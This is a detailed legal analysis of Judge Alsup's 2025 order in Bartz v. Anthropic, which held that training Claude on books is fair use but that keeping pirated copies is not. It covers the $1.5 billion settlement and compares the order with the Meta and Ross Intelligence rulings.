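# Judge William Alsup's holding that training Claude on books is transformative fair use

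## The case, the copies and the fair use test

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three authors filed in August 2024 against Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, in the federal trial court for Northern California. Claude runs on large language models, programs that take in text and return new text. Companies build ("train") these models by processing enormous quantities of existing writing, and Anthropic's training material included books. Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, sued over four novels, Charles Graeber over two works of non-fiction, and Kirk Wallace Johnson over three. None of them had given Anthropic permission to use their books. The case went to Judge William Alsup, who had earlier presided over Oracle's copyright suit against Google.

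On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the 32-page *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Fair use is the defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Alsup held that Anthropic's copying of the books to train its models was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning print books that the company had bought, then discarding the paper, was also a fair use, but for the much narrower reason that one copy merely replaced another. He refused to excuse the millions of pirated books that Anthropic had gathered into a permanent library, and sent that part of the case towards a trial.

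### One book on its way into the models

Anthropic's library held four pirated copies of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, from three collections. Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books, in January or February 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic knew that all of these were pirated. It could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

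At least one more copy came from scanning print books. In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and had his team buy print books in bulk, many second-hand. Contractors stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and discarded the originals. The scans included all nine plaintiffs' books.

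Pirated files and scans alike went into a central store that staff called a "research library". These are the library copies. Engineers browsed them, picked the sets and subsets they thought best for a given model, and kept adjusting the selection. Each book they picked then went through four kinds of copying, which produced the training copies:

1. Engineers made a working copy of the book from the library for the training set.
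2. They made a cleaned copy, without headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated or low-value text. They could also drop duplicate books at this point.
3. They turned the cleaned copy into a tokenized copy. Software reduced some words to simpler forms ("studying" to "study"), cut the text into short runs of characters and swapped each run for numbers from a dictionary that Anthropic had made. Training copied these numbers over and over, working out statistical relationships among trillions of word fragments.
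4. The finished model, according to the authors, still held a "compressed" copy of each book, from which it could have recited the text almost word for word. Alsup assumed this without deciding it.

*The Feather Thief* itself may not have gone through every stage. Alsup wrote only that at least one work by each author did, and Johnson's could have been another title. Anthropic had told the authors that it could not practically count its copies. It had also handed over a spreadsheet showing the make-up of various training sets, but clawed it back in April 2025.

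### The four factors and transformative use

Section 107 gives no formula. It names some typical fair purposes, such as criticism, teaching and research, and then lists four factors that a court must consider. Alsup came to these results for each group of copies:

| Factor | Training copies | Scanned library copies | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
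| Nature of the copyrighted work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount and substantiality of the portion used | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market for, or value of, the work | For fair use | Neutral | Against |

The nature of the work counted against Anthropic for all the copies because the books were expressive writing, which copyright protects more strongly than bare fact. For the amount copied, a court asks whether it was reasonable for the purpose, so even copying a whole book can satisfy this factor. The court then weighs the factors together in light of copyright's purpose, rather than counting how many favor each side.

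Most of the argument in AI cases is about the first factor, and particularly about whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original work. The Supreme Court adopted the term in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The justices asked whether the new work merely took the place of the old one or added something new. They held that the more transformative a use is, the less other considerations, such as the copyist's commercial motive, weigh against it.

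In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court limited that idea. Warhol had made silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one to a magazine publisher. The portrait's new style and meaning were not enough to make the first factor favour the foundation, because the licensed image served the same purpose as the photograph, illustrating a magazine piece about Prince. The Court ruled only on that licence and left open whether other uses of the image would be fair.

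Alsup took two rules from *Warhol*. When someone uses a work in several ways, a court must judge each use separately. It must also judge objectively, by what the copyist did with the work, not what the copyist intended. He illustrated the first rule with an older case against the oil company Texaco, whose employees used scientific articles in a central library, in personal desk collections and in the laboratory. Texaco had paid for the library copies, the desk copies infringed, and copying for the laboratory might have been fair but hardly ever happened.

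Anthropic argued that it had only one use for the books, training. Alsup found that keeping them was a separate use, since the company had kept pirated books "forever", including books it had decided never to train on. Separating the uses helped Anthropic because the piracy did not count against the training, but it also meant that the training could not excuse the piracy.

Anthropic (2025) challenged the split in a brief of August 4, asking Alsup either to let it appeal at once or to reconsider. Its lawyers argued that the statute's word "purpose" means the ultimate purpose, and that an AI company downloads and stores books only to develop models. The argument has some force, since it is hard to say what else Anthropic wanted a library for. But Anthropic also mentioned in the brief that it used the LibGen books to run a filter that stops Claude from reproducing copyrighted text. That is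 at least a use other than training, even if Anthropic counted it as part of developing models.

### Whose facts the judge used

Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on fair use alone. A judge can grant that only if the side asking would win even on its opponent's version of the disputed facts. Alsup therefore assumed that the models had memorized the authors' books, and that Anthropic had chosen those books for the quality of the writing and could have managed without them. He also assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works and that a market in training licences could develop. He held the gaps in the record, including the missing spreadsheet, against Anthropic.

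Alsup held that training was fair use even while assuming that Claude's models contain books and that a licensing market would develop. This makes the holding stronger than if he had accepted Anthropic's position on both points. But neither assumption is a finding, so nobody can cite the order as proof of either.

The procedure also matters for the piracy ruling, in which Alsup did no more than deny Anthropic's motion. *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that he found the company had violated the authors' rights by saving pirated books. But the authors had not moved for judgment themselves, and if they had, he would have had to read the disputed facts in Anthropic's favor. His language left little doubt that he sided with the authors on the downloading. Still, when the settlement later came before him, he called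 their case on that issue strong but not assured of success at trial, a remark recorded in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

### Does the training holding cover pirated books?

Many summaries attach a condition to the holding. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that training was legal "as long as the company pays for the books it uses". The entry in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, gives the holding without that condition.

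The wording of the order mostly supports the Copyright Office. Alsup's opening summary covers "the use of the books at issue to train Claude and its precursors", and those books came from pirate sites as well as shops. His final ruling, that "the training use was a fair use", also doesn't mention their source. On three of the four factors he ruled separately on bought and pirated library copies, but he never divided the training copies that way. He denied Anthropic a ruling that "the pirated library copies must be treated as training copies", which it would hardly have wanted unless training copies were protected.

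The order cites evidence that Anthropic trained models on pirated text from at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. In the settlement, Anthropic represented that no part of those two collections was in the training data of any commercially released model. Both statements can be true if the models trained on the pirated text stayed inside the company. The representation does not mention Books3.

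Two passages count against that reading. When discussing the scanned books, Alsup added that the further copies made from them for training were also transformative, but he wrote no matching sentence about the pirated books. He also doubted that anyone could ever show that pirating a book they could have bought was reasonably necessary to a later fair use. He wrote that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately puts the copy to a transformative use and then deletes it.

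That second passage is dictum, a remark that may persuade a later judge but is not part of the holding. Right after it, Alsup said he need not decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies for other purposes. The passage also covers only the download, not the copies that engineers make afterwards for training. Still, it sounds decisive, which probably explains the summaries.

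The better reading is that training was fair use whatever the source of the book, while taking the book from a pirate site was a separate act, not excused by the training. For a company deciding where to get its books, this is close to NPR's version, but it differs in what an author can sue over. If a company downloaded an author's novel from LibGen and trained a model on it, the author would have a claim for the download and the library copy, but not for the training or any copy left inside the model. Alsup expressly left open whether copies made from the library for purposes other than training were fair use.

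### The settlement and the order's legal status

A district court's ruling binds no other court, and even another judge in the same building may disagree. By Anthropic's account, one soon did on piracy. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit, two days after Alsup. Anthropic told Alsup that it would have won outright before Chhabria on materially identical facts.

Only an appeal could have made the training holding binding law for the western states, and nobody brought one. Anthropic had no reason to challenge a point it had won. Its motion for an early appeal challenged the library ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that Anthropic's separate petition to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, challenged the decision to let the authors sue as a class. The authors would normally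 have had to wait for a final judgment to appeal, and both sides signed a settlement term sheet in August 2025 before there was one.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books before fees and costs, and to destroy its LibGen and PiLiMi files. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. Under the approval order, class members gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claims about AI outputs and about anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

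Two appeals followed, both from law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, noticed that one notice of appeal covered the judgment and "all prior orders encompassed in that decision", which could be read broadly to include the order on fair use. The firms that filed it said they would focus on fees, and *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) describes both appeals as confined to fees. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on September 2, states that no class member or objector appealed in time, and that both sides agree the settlement has taken effect because the two appeals relate solely to fees.

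After the approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today". That is true in the sense that no higher court has overturned it, but other judges don't have to follow one trial judge's ruling. The question can still reach the Ninth Circuit through other cases. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are pursuing their own suits against Anthropic, Claims Journal reported in July 2026. In June 2026, thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his ruling for Meta, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

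## Why the order found training transformative

Other judges don't have to follow the holding, so its influence depends on how well the reasoning persuades them. Judge Alsup, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explained in about three pages of the order why training is transformative. He defined the use, called it transformative ("spectacularly so"), and then rejected three arguments from the authors. The first two concerned the similarity between a model and a human reader. The third was that computers should not be free to do what people do, and in addressing it he discussed the precedents.

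### The use and the "orthogonal" argument

His reasoning has four steps:

1. Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a finished model could take in new text and return new text, as if it were a person reading a prompt and writing a reply.
2. That purpose differs from the ordinary use of a book.
3. It is "orthogonal" to anything a copyright owner could rightly expect to control. Leaving it free therefore promotes progress without weakening the incentive to write.
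4. Any copies that training reasonably required, including copies inside the model, share its transformative purpose.

The definition in the first step combines mapping statistical relationships, which is unlike anything people do with a novel, with returning new text, which is much closer to what novelists do. Alsup accepted that Anthropic valued such books because its customers wanted Claude to write as accurately and compellingly as the books' authors. A critic of the holding could describe the same conduct as copying good prose to build a machine that produces good prose. Both descriptions are accurate, and Alsup did not explain why his should govern.

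The word "orthogonal" comes from *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court compared the purpose of Andy Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans with the purpose of the cans' label. The label advertises soup, while the paintings comment on consumerism, a purpose the Court called "orthogonal to advertising soup". Alsup instead compared a use with what an owner "rightly could expect to control". Nobody can know what an owner may rightly control without first knowing which uses are fair, so the third step, put that way, mostly restates the conclusion.

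Alsup did better later, when discussing the amount copied. He called the training copies "as orthogonal as can be imagined to the ordinary use of a book", which is the comparison *Warhol* calls for. But Warhol's soup can paintings had a second justification, because they commented on the label itself. A model trained on *The Feather Thief* is not a comment on that book, so Alsup needed some other reason for copying it in particular, and he looked for one under the third factor.

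### A transformative technology

When he weighed the factors at the end, Alsup wrote that the technology was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Here "transformative" describes the technology's effect on society, whereas in fair use law it describes how the copied work is used. A technology can change society even if the copying behind it merely replaces purchases. The photocopier changed office life, but Texaco still infringed when its employees photocopied articles to keep at their desks.

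The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, a response from an advocacy group for copyright owners, treats the sentence as evidence of a "rose-colored view" that made the outcome inevitable. This probably goes too far, because the sentence comes after Alsup has gone through all four factors, and his first-factor argument doesn't depend on how important AI will be.

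Mixing the senses of "transformative" may still have affected how transformative Alsup found the use. Under *Campbell*, the more transformative a use is, the less weight other factors carry against fair use. Alsup gave reasons for thinking that the purpose was different, but hardly any for superlatives like "exceedingly", and admiration for the technology is one plausible source of them.

### Two precedents about legal research

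The plaintiffs relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a court had rejected a fair use defense for AI training a few months earlier. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors add to opinions on its Westlaw service. The "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had already linked to the headnote.

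Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the US District Court for the District of Delaware, revised his 2023 opinion in February 2025 and ruled that Ross's copying of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. Alsup distinguished the case because Bibas had twice stressed that Ross's tool was "not generative AI", and because Ross had used one system for finding court opinions to train a competing system for finding court opinions.

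Alsup thought a closer comparison would be an AI tool trained on opinions, briefs and law review articles to answer prompts with "fresh legal writing". He wrote that Judge Jed Rakoff had found fair use on facts "much like those" in *White v. West Publishing* (2014).

The facts of *White* were quite different. Edward White, a lawyer, sued West and LexisNexis for putting briefs he had filed in court into their commercial databases. The companies made the briefs searchable, coded them and linked them to other material. Subscribers could read the briefs themselves, but neither database generated new text. Rakoff found the use transformative because White had written the briefs to win a case for his clients, while the companies used them to build a research tool and added their own editorial work.

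*White* helps Anthropic in one way. West could sell subscribers access to whole briefs, and Anthropic might have an easier case because it copied whole books but showed readers none of them. But briefs are functional documents, so the second factor favoured West, whereas it went against Anthropic. Rakoff also found that no licensing market for briefs existed or was likely to develop, because negotiating with so many lawyers would cost too much. Alsup assumed that a market in training licences could develop, so *White* is no guide to the hardest part of the authors' case.

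Comparing the two precedents also casts doubt on the distinction Alsup drew between them. Both involved tools that helped lawyers find existing text, and neither tool was generative. Yet the copyist, West, won in *White*, while the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, won in *Ross*. The outcomes differed because the copyist in *Ross* used the material for the same purpose as its owner, and the copyist in *White* did not. Headnotes exist for legal research, whereas briefs do not.

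### The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed Bibas's decision. It was the first ruling on fair use in AI training from any US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, acknowledged that AI may affect many parts of American life but called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Alsup had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the technology's importance.

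For the first factor, the court compared Ross's ultimate purpose with Thomson Reuters's. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had even used the headnotes to train its own AI search function. The court therefore found a "highly similar purpose". Ross answered that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's reply that training was "an intermediate step" taken for the benefit of the research platform, and that the use was "minimally transformative at best".

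This leaves Alsup's result standing but changes what has to support it. Of his two grounds for distinguishing *Ross*, the lack of direct competition is now the stronger. Claude is not a rival edition of Andrea Bartz's novels, and novelists don't sell text-prediction software. The other ground, that Claude is generative, is still a factual difference. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's tool "was not a generative AI" because it created no new expression, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this. But under a test based on similar purposes, being generative does not by itself make a product safe. If Ross had trained a chatbot on the headnotes to answer the same research questions in fresh prose, the chatbot would still have served the same purpose as Westlaw. That chatbot is close to the "better analogue" Alsup proposed.

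The Third Circuit's willingness to look past training to the finished product is more awkward for Anthropic. A reader who wants to understand cancer immunotherapy can buy Charles Graeber's *The Breakthrough* or ask Claude. For that reader, the book and Claude serve overlapping purposes, even if Claude never repeats a sentence of the book. Most of what Claude does, such as writing software, has no such overlap, so a judge applying the Third Circuit's approach would have to decide how broadly to describe the product. Alsup avoided the problem by describing the use in terms of the model.

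Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the same group of copyright owners that attacked Alsup's order. The nonprofit Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), considers the decision a disservice to fair use. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that the headnotes were less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross lost even though the second factor favours the authors in those suits more than it favoured Thomson Reuters.

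### Why whole books were "reasonably necessary"

The fourth step in Alsup's argument covered only copies that training "reasonably required". He addressed that condition under the third fair use factor, the amount copied. He had already found the purpose transformative, and Anthropic had to show that copying whole books was reasonably necessary for that purpose.

The authors argued that training didn't need their books. Alsup called this their stronger point and accepted that Anthropic could have hired staff writers to produce good examples, paid engineers to improve bad ones, or spent more on computing. He also read *Warhol* as requiring a "particularly compelling justification" when a copyist could have managed without the work.

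Alsup justified the copying by the scale of training. A model needs billions of words, which would mean millions of books if Anthropic used only books, and hundreds of thousands even if books were a small part of the mix. Because using so many was reasonable, he wrote, using any one of them "was about as reasonable as the next". He added that Anthropic had shown the public none of the text.

The point about scale explains why a company can't justify every title separately. It also has the odd consequence that the more books a company copies, the weaker any one author's objection becomes. And the alternatives Alsup listed were possible, but more expensive. When he turned to the pirated library, he refused to let Anthropic take copies just because that made a fair use "especially simple or cost-effective". He could treat training differently because he had already found it transformative, so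 his conclusion on the third factor depended largely on his finding on the first.

### The market for training licences

The finding that training was transformative matters most in the fourth factor, market harm. The authors argued that unlicensed training would destroy an emerging market in training licences, and Alsup noted that another major technology company had reached such a deal with a major publisher. Anthropic replied that negotiating with every owner would cost more than the licences were worth, so it would either stop dealing with owners or stop building models. The evidence could support either account, so Alsup assumed that the authors were right. But he still held that the market didn't count, because it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

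Bibas had taken the opposite view in *Ross*, stating that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup didn't mention that statement when he discussed licensing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bibas had found that Ross's use was not transformative and so had no reason to exclude the market for that use. The Third Circuit affirmed his judgment, which does not by itself mean that it adopted all of his reasons.

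Alsup's reasoning looks circular. He found training to be fair use partly because it harms no market that counts, but he excluded the licensing market because training is fair use. He also set aside precedents that had counted lost licence fees, on the ground that they involved rights "legally reserved" to the owner. That assumes an answer to the question he had to decide, which was whether the law reserves training to the owner. The Copyright Alliance complained that he gave no explanation, and pointed out that the statute refers to harm to a work's "potential market".

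The authors' position is also circular. Any copyist could have paid for a licence, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would weigh against every fair use, including parody and criticism. Courts therefore have to limit which lost fees count. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, counted only those from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" licensing markets. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), it held that owners cannot close off a transformative use merely by offering licences for it.

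Those cases suggest the best answer on Alsup's behalf. A court first decides from the purpose alone whether a use is transformative, and only then asks which markets belong to the owner, so the first question doesn't depend on the second. This approach also explains most of the cases Alsup set aside, because the buyer of each licence wanted the expression itself, whereas nobody uses a training licence to read the authors' books. Texaco's scientists, for example, wanted to read the articles. In *Fox News v. TVEyes*, subscribers watched clips of Fox's broadcasts, and the Second Circuit counted Fox's lost licensing revenue even though it found the service somewhat transformative.

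Alsup's order includes almost none of this answer, and the answer is weak because Anthropic did want the expression, at least as an example for its models to learn from. Under *TVEyes*, a finding of transformation also doesn't automatically remove a licensing market from the analysis. Alsup's rejection of training licences is therefore defensible, but it depends heavily on his being right about the first factor.

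### The objection from *Warhol*

That dependence is the Copyright Alliance's main complaint. It argues that *Warhol* warned courts against letting transformativeness control the whole analysis, and that Alsup let it do so after "little explanation of why training is transformative". It also argues that he ignored the commercial nature of training, and that a use with the same ultimate purpose as the original can never be transformative.

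Alsup should have weighed Anthropic's commercial status in his first-factor analysis of training, even though a strongly transformative use could have outweighed it. He discussed that status when he considered the scanned library copies, but not when he analyzed training under the first factor, although Claude was bringing in more than a billion dollars a year.

The point about ultimate purpose is overstated. Under *Warhol*, the first factor is likely to weigh against a commercial use that shares the original's purpose, unless the copyist has some other justification. Alsup did look for a justification, though only under the third factor. Under each of the three factors that favoured Anthropic, he also relied on a ground separate from transformation, which was that Claude showed its users no infringing text.

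The finding has respectable support. Judge Chhabria, who criticized Alsup's treatment of market harm, also found training highly transformative in *Kadrey*. *Fair Learning* (2021), by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, had already argued that copying a work to learn from its unprotected parts, such as facts and ideas, should be presumptively fair. Alsup similarly observed that copyright does not cover methods, concepts or principles. The learning argument is harder to apply here because he assumed that Anthropic picked the books for their expression, which copyright does protect. A defender can reply that choosing a book for its fine prose is different from taking the prose, and that nobody owns general lessons about composition. This reasoning is fuller than the order's, and it works only to the extent that the model learns such lessons instead of storing the sentences.

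The same arguments are now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, where OpenAI and its co-defendants have moved for summary judgment. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance filed a brief against them, arguing that training is not transformative, that even if it were, that would not settle the matter, and that the defendants are wrong to rely on Alsup and Chhabria. As evidence of a working licensing market, the Alliance cites deals between *The New York Times* and Amazon, Axel Springer and OpenAI, and Getty Images and Perplexity. Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions in *Texaco*, *TVEyes* and *Bill Graham*, which did not bind Alsup in California.

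## The comparison with readers and schoolchildren

None of Judge Alsup's precedents involved a machine that writes, so he reasoned partly by comparing the model with people. He made such comparisons three times in his order, each time in answer to a different argument.

Alsup began with the authors' argument, as he described it, that using books to train Claude was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that authors should therefore be able to forbid it. He replied that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but charging them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

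The plaintiffs also argued that Anthropic wanted its models to memorize the creative elements of their books, not just the elements that copyright doesn't protect. Alsup replied by imagining someone who reads all the modern classics for their exceptional expression, memorizes them and writes in a blend of their styles. He wrote that this person would not infringe copyright, because section 102(b) of the Copyright Act leaves methods, concepts and principles unprotected.

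Alsup turns to the schoolchildren much later, under the fourth factor, market harm. The authors predicted that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works, and Alsup assumed that it would. He held that this complaint was "no different" from complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. That comparison and a citation to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) make up nearly his whole answer to the prediction. The result therefore depends more on the schoolchildren comparison than on the comparisons with the reader and the memorizer, which he used only to answer objections to a finding he supported in other ways.

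### If training is like reading

Alsup cited page 16 of the plaintiff authors' brief for the comparison between the model and a human reader. The comparison makes sense as an argument against transformative use. People buy books to read and learn from them, so if training is a kind of reading, it has the same purpose as the ordinary use of a book. Law professors supporting the authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the similar suit over Meta's Llama models, made this argument.

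Alsup addressed a different question, whether an author may control learning at all. He never explained how training could be like a person's reading and also "orthogonal" to the ordinary use of a book, which is to read it. One way to reconcile the two is that a model is allowed to take the same lessons from a book as a reader, even though it processes the pages quite differently. But then the likeness to a reader is not evidence that training has a transformative purpose.

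Judge Vince Chhabria found training highly transformative without relying on this comparison. In a case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he denied that a model reads as a person does. He described training as removing a word from a passage, having the model predict it, adjusting the model, and repeating this billions or trillions of times. He also distinguished Meta from a professor who copies a book for one student, because Meta was building a tool that anyone could use and that could multiply creative expression in a way that teaching individuals could not.

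Alsup could therefore have reached the same result on the first factor without mentioning readers.

### Reading makes no copy

Readers owe nothing for reading because the Copyright Act gives authors no right over it. Section 106 gives them rights over acts such as reproducing a work, adapting it and distributing copies. Someone who reads a novel at home and remembers it does none of these, so needs no fair use defence. Anthropic copied each book it selected many times and needed a defence for every copy. The fact that reading is free of any such claim doesn't settle whether a company may copy millions of books to train a model.

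People who copy works to learn from them also need a defence to copyright infringement, and they don't always have one. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, the Second Circuit held that fair use did not cover the journal articles Texaco's scientists photocopied to keep in their offices.

The Copyright Office made much the same point about six weeks before Alsup ruled, in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training (May 2025), which doesn't bind the courts. It noted that a student can't rely on fair use to copy every book in the library for their education. The Office also thought that machine learning differs from human learning in ways that matter to copyright. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their personalities and histories, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale.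 Like Chhabria, the Office rejected the human analogy but still accepted that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative.

A defender of Alsup can reply that fair use exists to excuse copying, so the copies Anthropic made don't by themselves prove infringement. If nobody reads those copies, they may harm an author no more than a reader's memory does. This is a good answer about the copies, but it doesn't address how the finished model affects the author's market, where a model differs more from a reader. A person takes years to learn to write and can then write only so much, while Anthropic owns its models and can sell their output to any number of customers at once.

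The authors objected that computers should not be free to do whatever people do. Alsup gave that objection one sentence and answered it by distinguishing *Ross* and citing *White v. West*. He did not argue directly that a model and a reader are alike in the ways that matter. He could have based such an argument on section 102(b), which leaves ideas unprotected without mentioning who or what uses them.

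### Ideas, style and section 102(b)

Alsup cited three cases for the rule that ideas and methods are free for anyone to use. *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930) concerned the stock elements of a story, *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994) the design principles behind user-friendly software, and *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004) music theory and chord progressions. In each case, the copyright owner claimed that the defendant's finished work was too similar to their own.

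The cases are good authority on what Claude produces. If Claude writes in a style learned from thousands of books, no single author owns that style, and Chhabria agreed that copyright does not protect style. But the cases don't deal with someone who copies whole works in the process, as Anthropic did.

In *Sega v. Accolade*, the video game maker Accolade had copied Sega's code to take it apart and make games that ran on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind both Alsup and Chhabria, held that Accolade would probably succeed with a fair use defence. Accolade had copied expression, but only to reach the code's functional elements, which copyright doesn't protect.

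Meta relied on *Sega* too, but Chhabria refused to extend it to language models. A model learns statistics about word choice, word order, grammar and syntax, which writers use to express their ideas. He contrasted language models, which need good prose to produce good prose, with Google Books, whose search tool would work just as well if the scanned books were full of gibberish.

Alsup could not easily have disputed this, since he had accepted for the purposes of the motion that Anthropic chose the authors' books for their expression. The best reply is still Lemley and Casey's "fair learning" argument, which doesn't require a machine to resemble a person. The argument is strong for grammar and general technique, but it weakens as a model comes closer to reproducing what is distinctive about one writer. It easily covers Alsup's imaginary memorizer, because she wrote in a blend of what she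 had read.

### Schoolchildren and market dilution

Chhabria attacked the comparison with schoolchildren in the opening pages of his opinion. He wrote that, in its market effects, teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product with which one person could generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the comparison an "inapt analogy" that did not justify Alsup's neglect of market harm, which Chhabria considered the most important of the four fair use factors.

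In its place he set out a theory of market dilution, meaning harm to a work's sales from a flood of competing works that don't copy its expression. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, and the Supreme Court has held that the market harm that counts is substitution.
2. Someone who buys a romance novel written by a model, when they would have bought one written by a person, has substituted one for the other. It makes no difference that the new book copies nothing. Criticism and parody are different because a bad review can kill demand for a book without replacing it.
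3. In earlier cases a court compared the original with one new work, or with a tool that showed people parts of the original. Any indirect competition was too slight to matter. A language model can produce millions of works, so the harm can become substantial.
4. A court should compare the market with one in which companies train models without copyrighted books, rather than with one that has no models. Books make models better at long and creative writing, so training on them probably makes the flood worse.

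Judge Vince Chhabria expected AI-generated writing to hurt the market for some works more than others. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not. AI-generated mysteries would barely affect Agatha Christie's sales, though they could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed more vulnerable than literary novels.

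Meta, a group of law professors supporting it, and an article by Matthew Sag all took a position close to Alsup's, that a model's outputs count as market harm only if they infringe. A variation on his schoolchildren comparison shows the appeal of this position. Suppose a school illegally photocopied a novel for its writing class. The novelist could claim for lost sales, but hardly anyone would also count the novels that the pupils published twenty years later. The law does not normally treat a former pupil's competing book as part of the harm even when there was copying, so it isn't enough to answer Alsup that his schoolchildren copied nothing.

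Under Chhabria's theory, the pupils' books would count as market harm in principle but be too few to matter, while under Alsup's they would never count, however many there were. The statute's wording favours Chhabria, since it refers to the "effect of the use upon the potential market" without limiting the effect to infringing substitutes. The Copyright Office read it the same way in its May 2025 report, while admitting that this was uncharted territory. Alsup's view fits better with copyright's aim of getting more works written. Chhabria himself counted Llama's help in creating new expression as a public benefit that slightly favoured Meta, so under his fourth factor the same text can count both for and against fair use.

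Any answer has to account for scale, which Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren leaves out. He assumed an explosion of competing works and then treated it as no different from what a school produces. He may still be right that competition of this kind never counts, but the comparison doesn't prove it. He needed *Sega* for that, and Chhabria had a plausible reason for distinguishing *Sega*, which was that the competing games in that line of cases did not benefit from the creative expression their makers had copied.

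The dispute also calls into question how the first and fourth factors relate. Normally, the more a use differs in purpose from the original, the less likely it is to replace the original. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) argues that AI training disrupts that relationship. Chhabria's theory depends on this disruption, because he thought a use could be highly transformative and still ruin the market for the original works.

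### Why Meta still won

Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* had hardly argued dilution. They didn't mention it in their complaint or their motion for summary judgment. They relied mainly on lost licence fees, but Chhabria agreed with Alsup that authors have no right to the market for training licences. They also argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from them.

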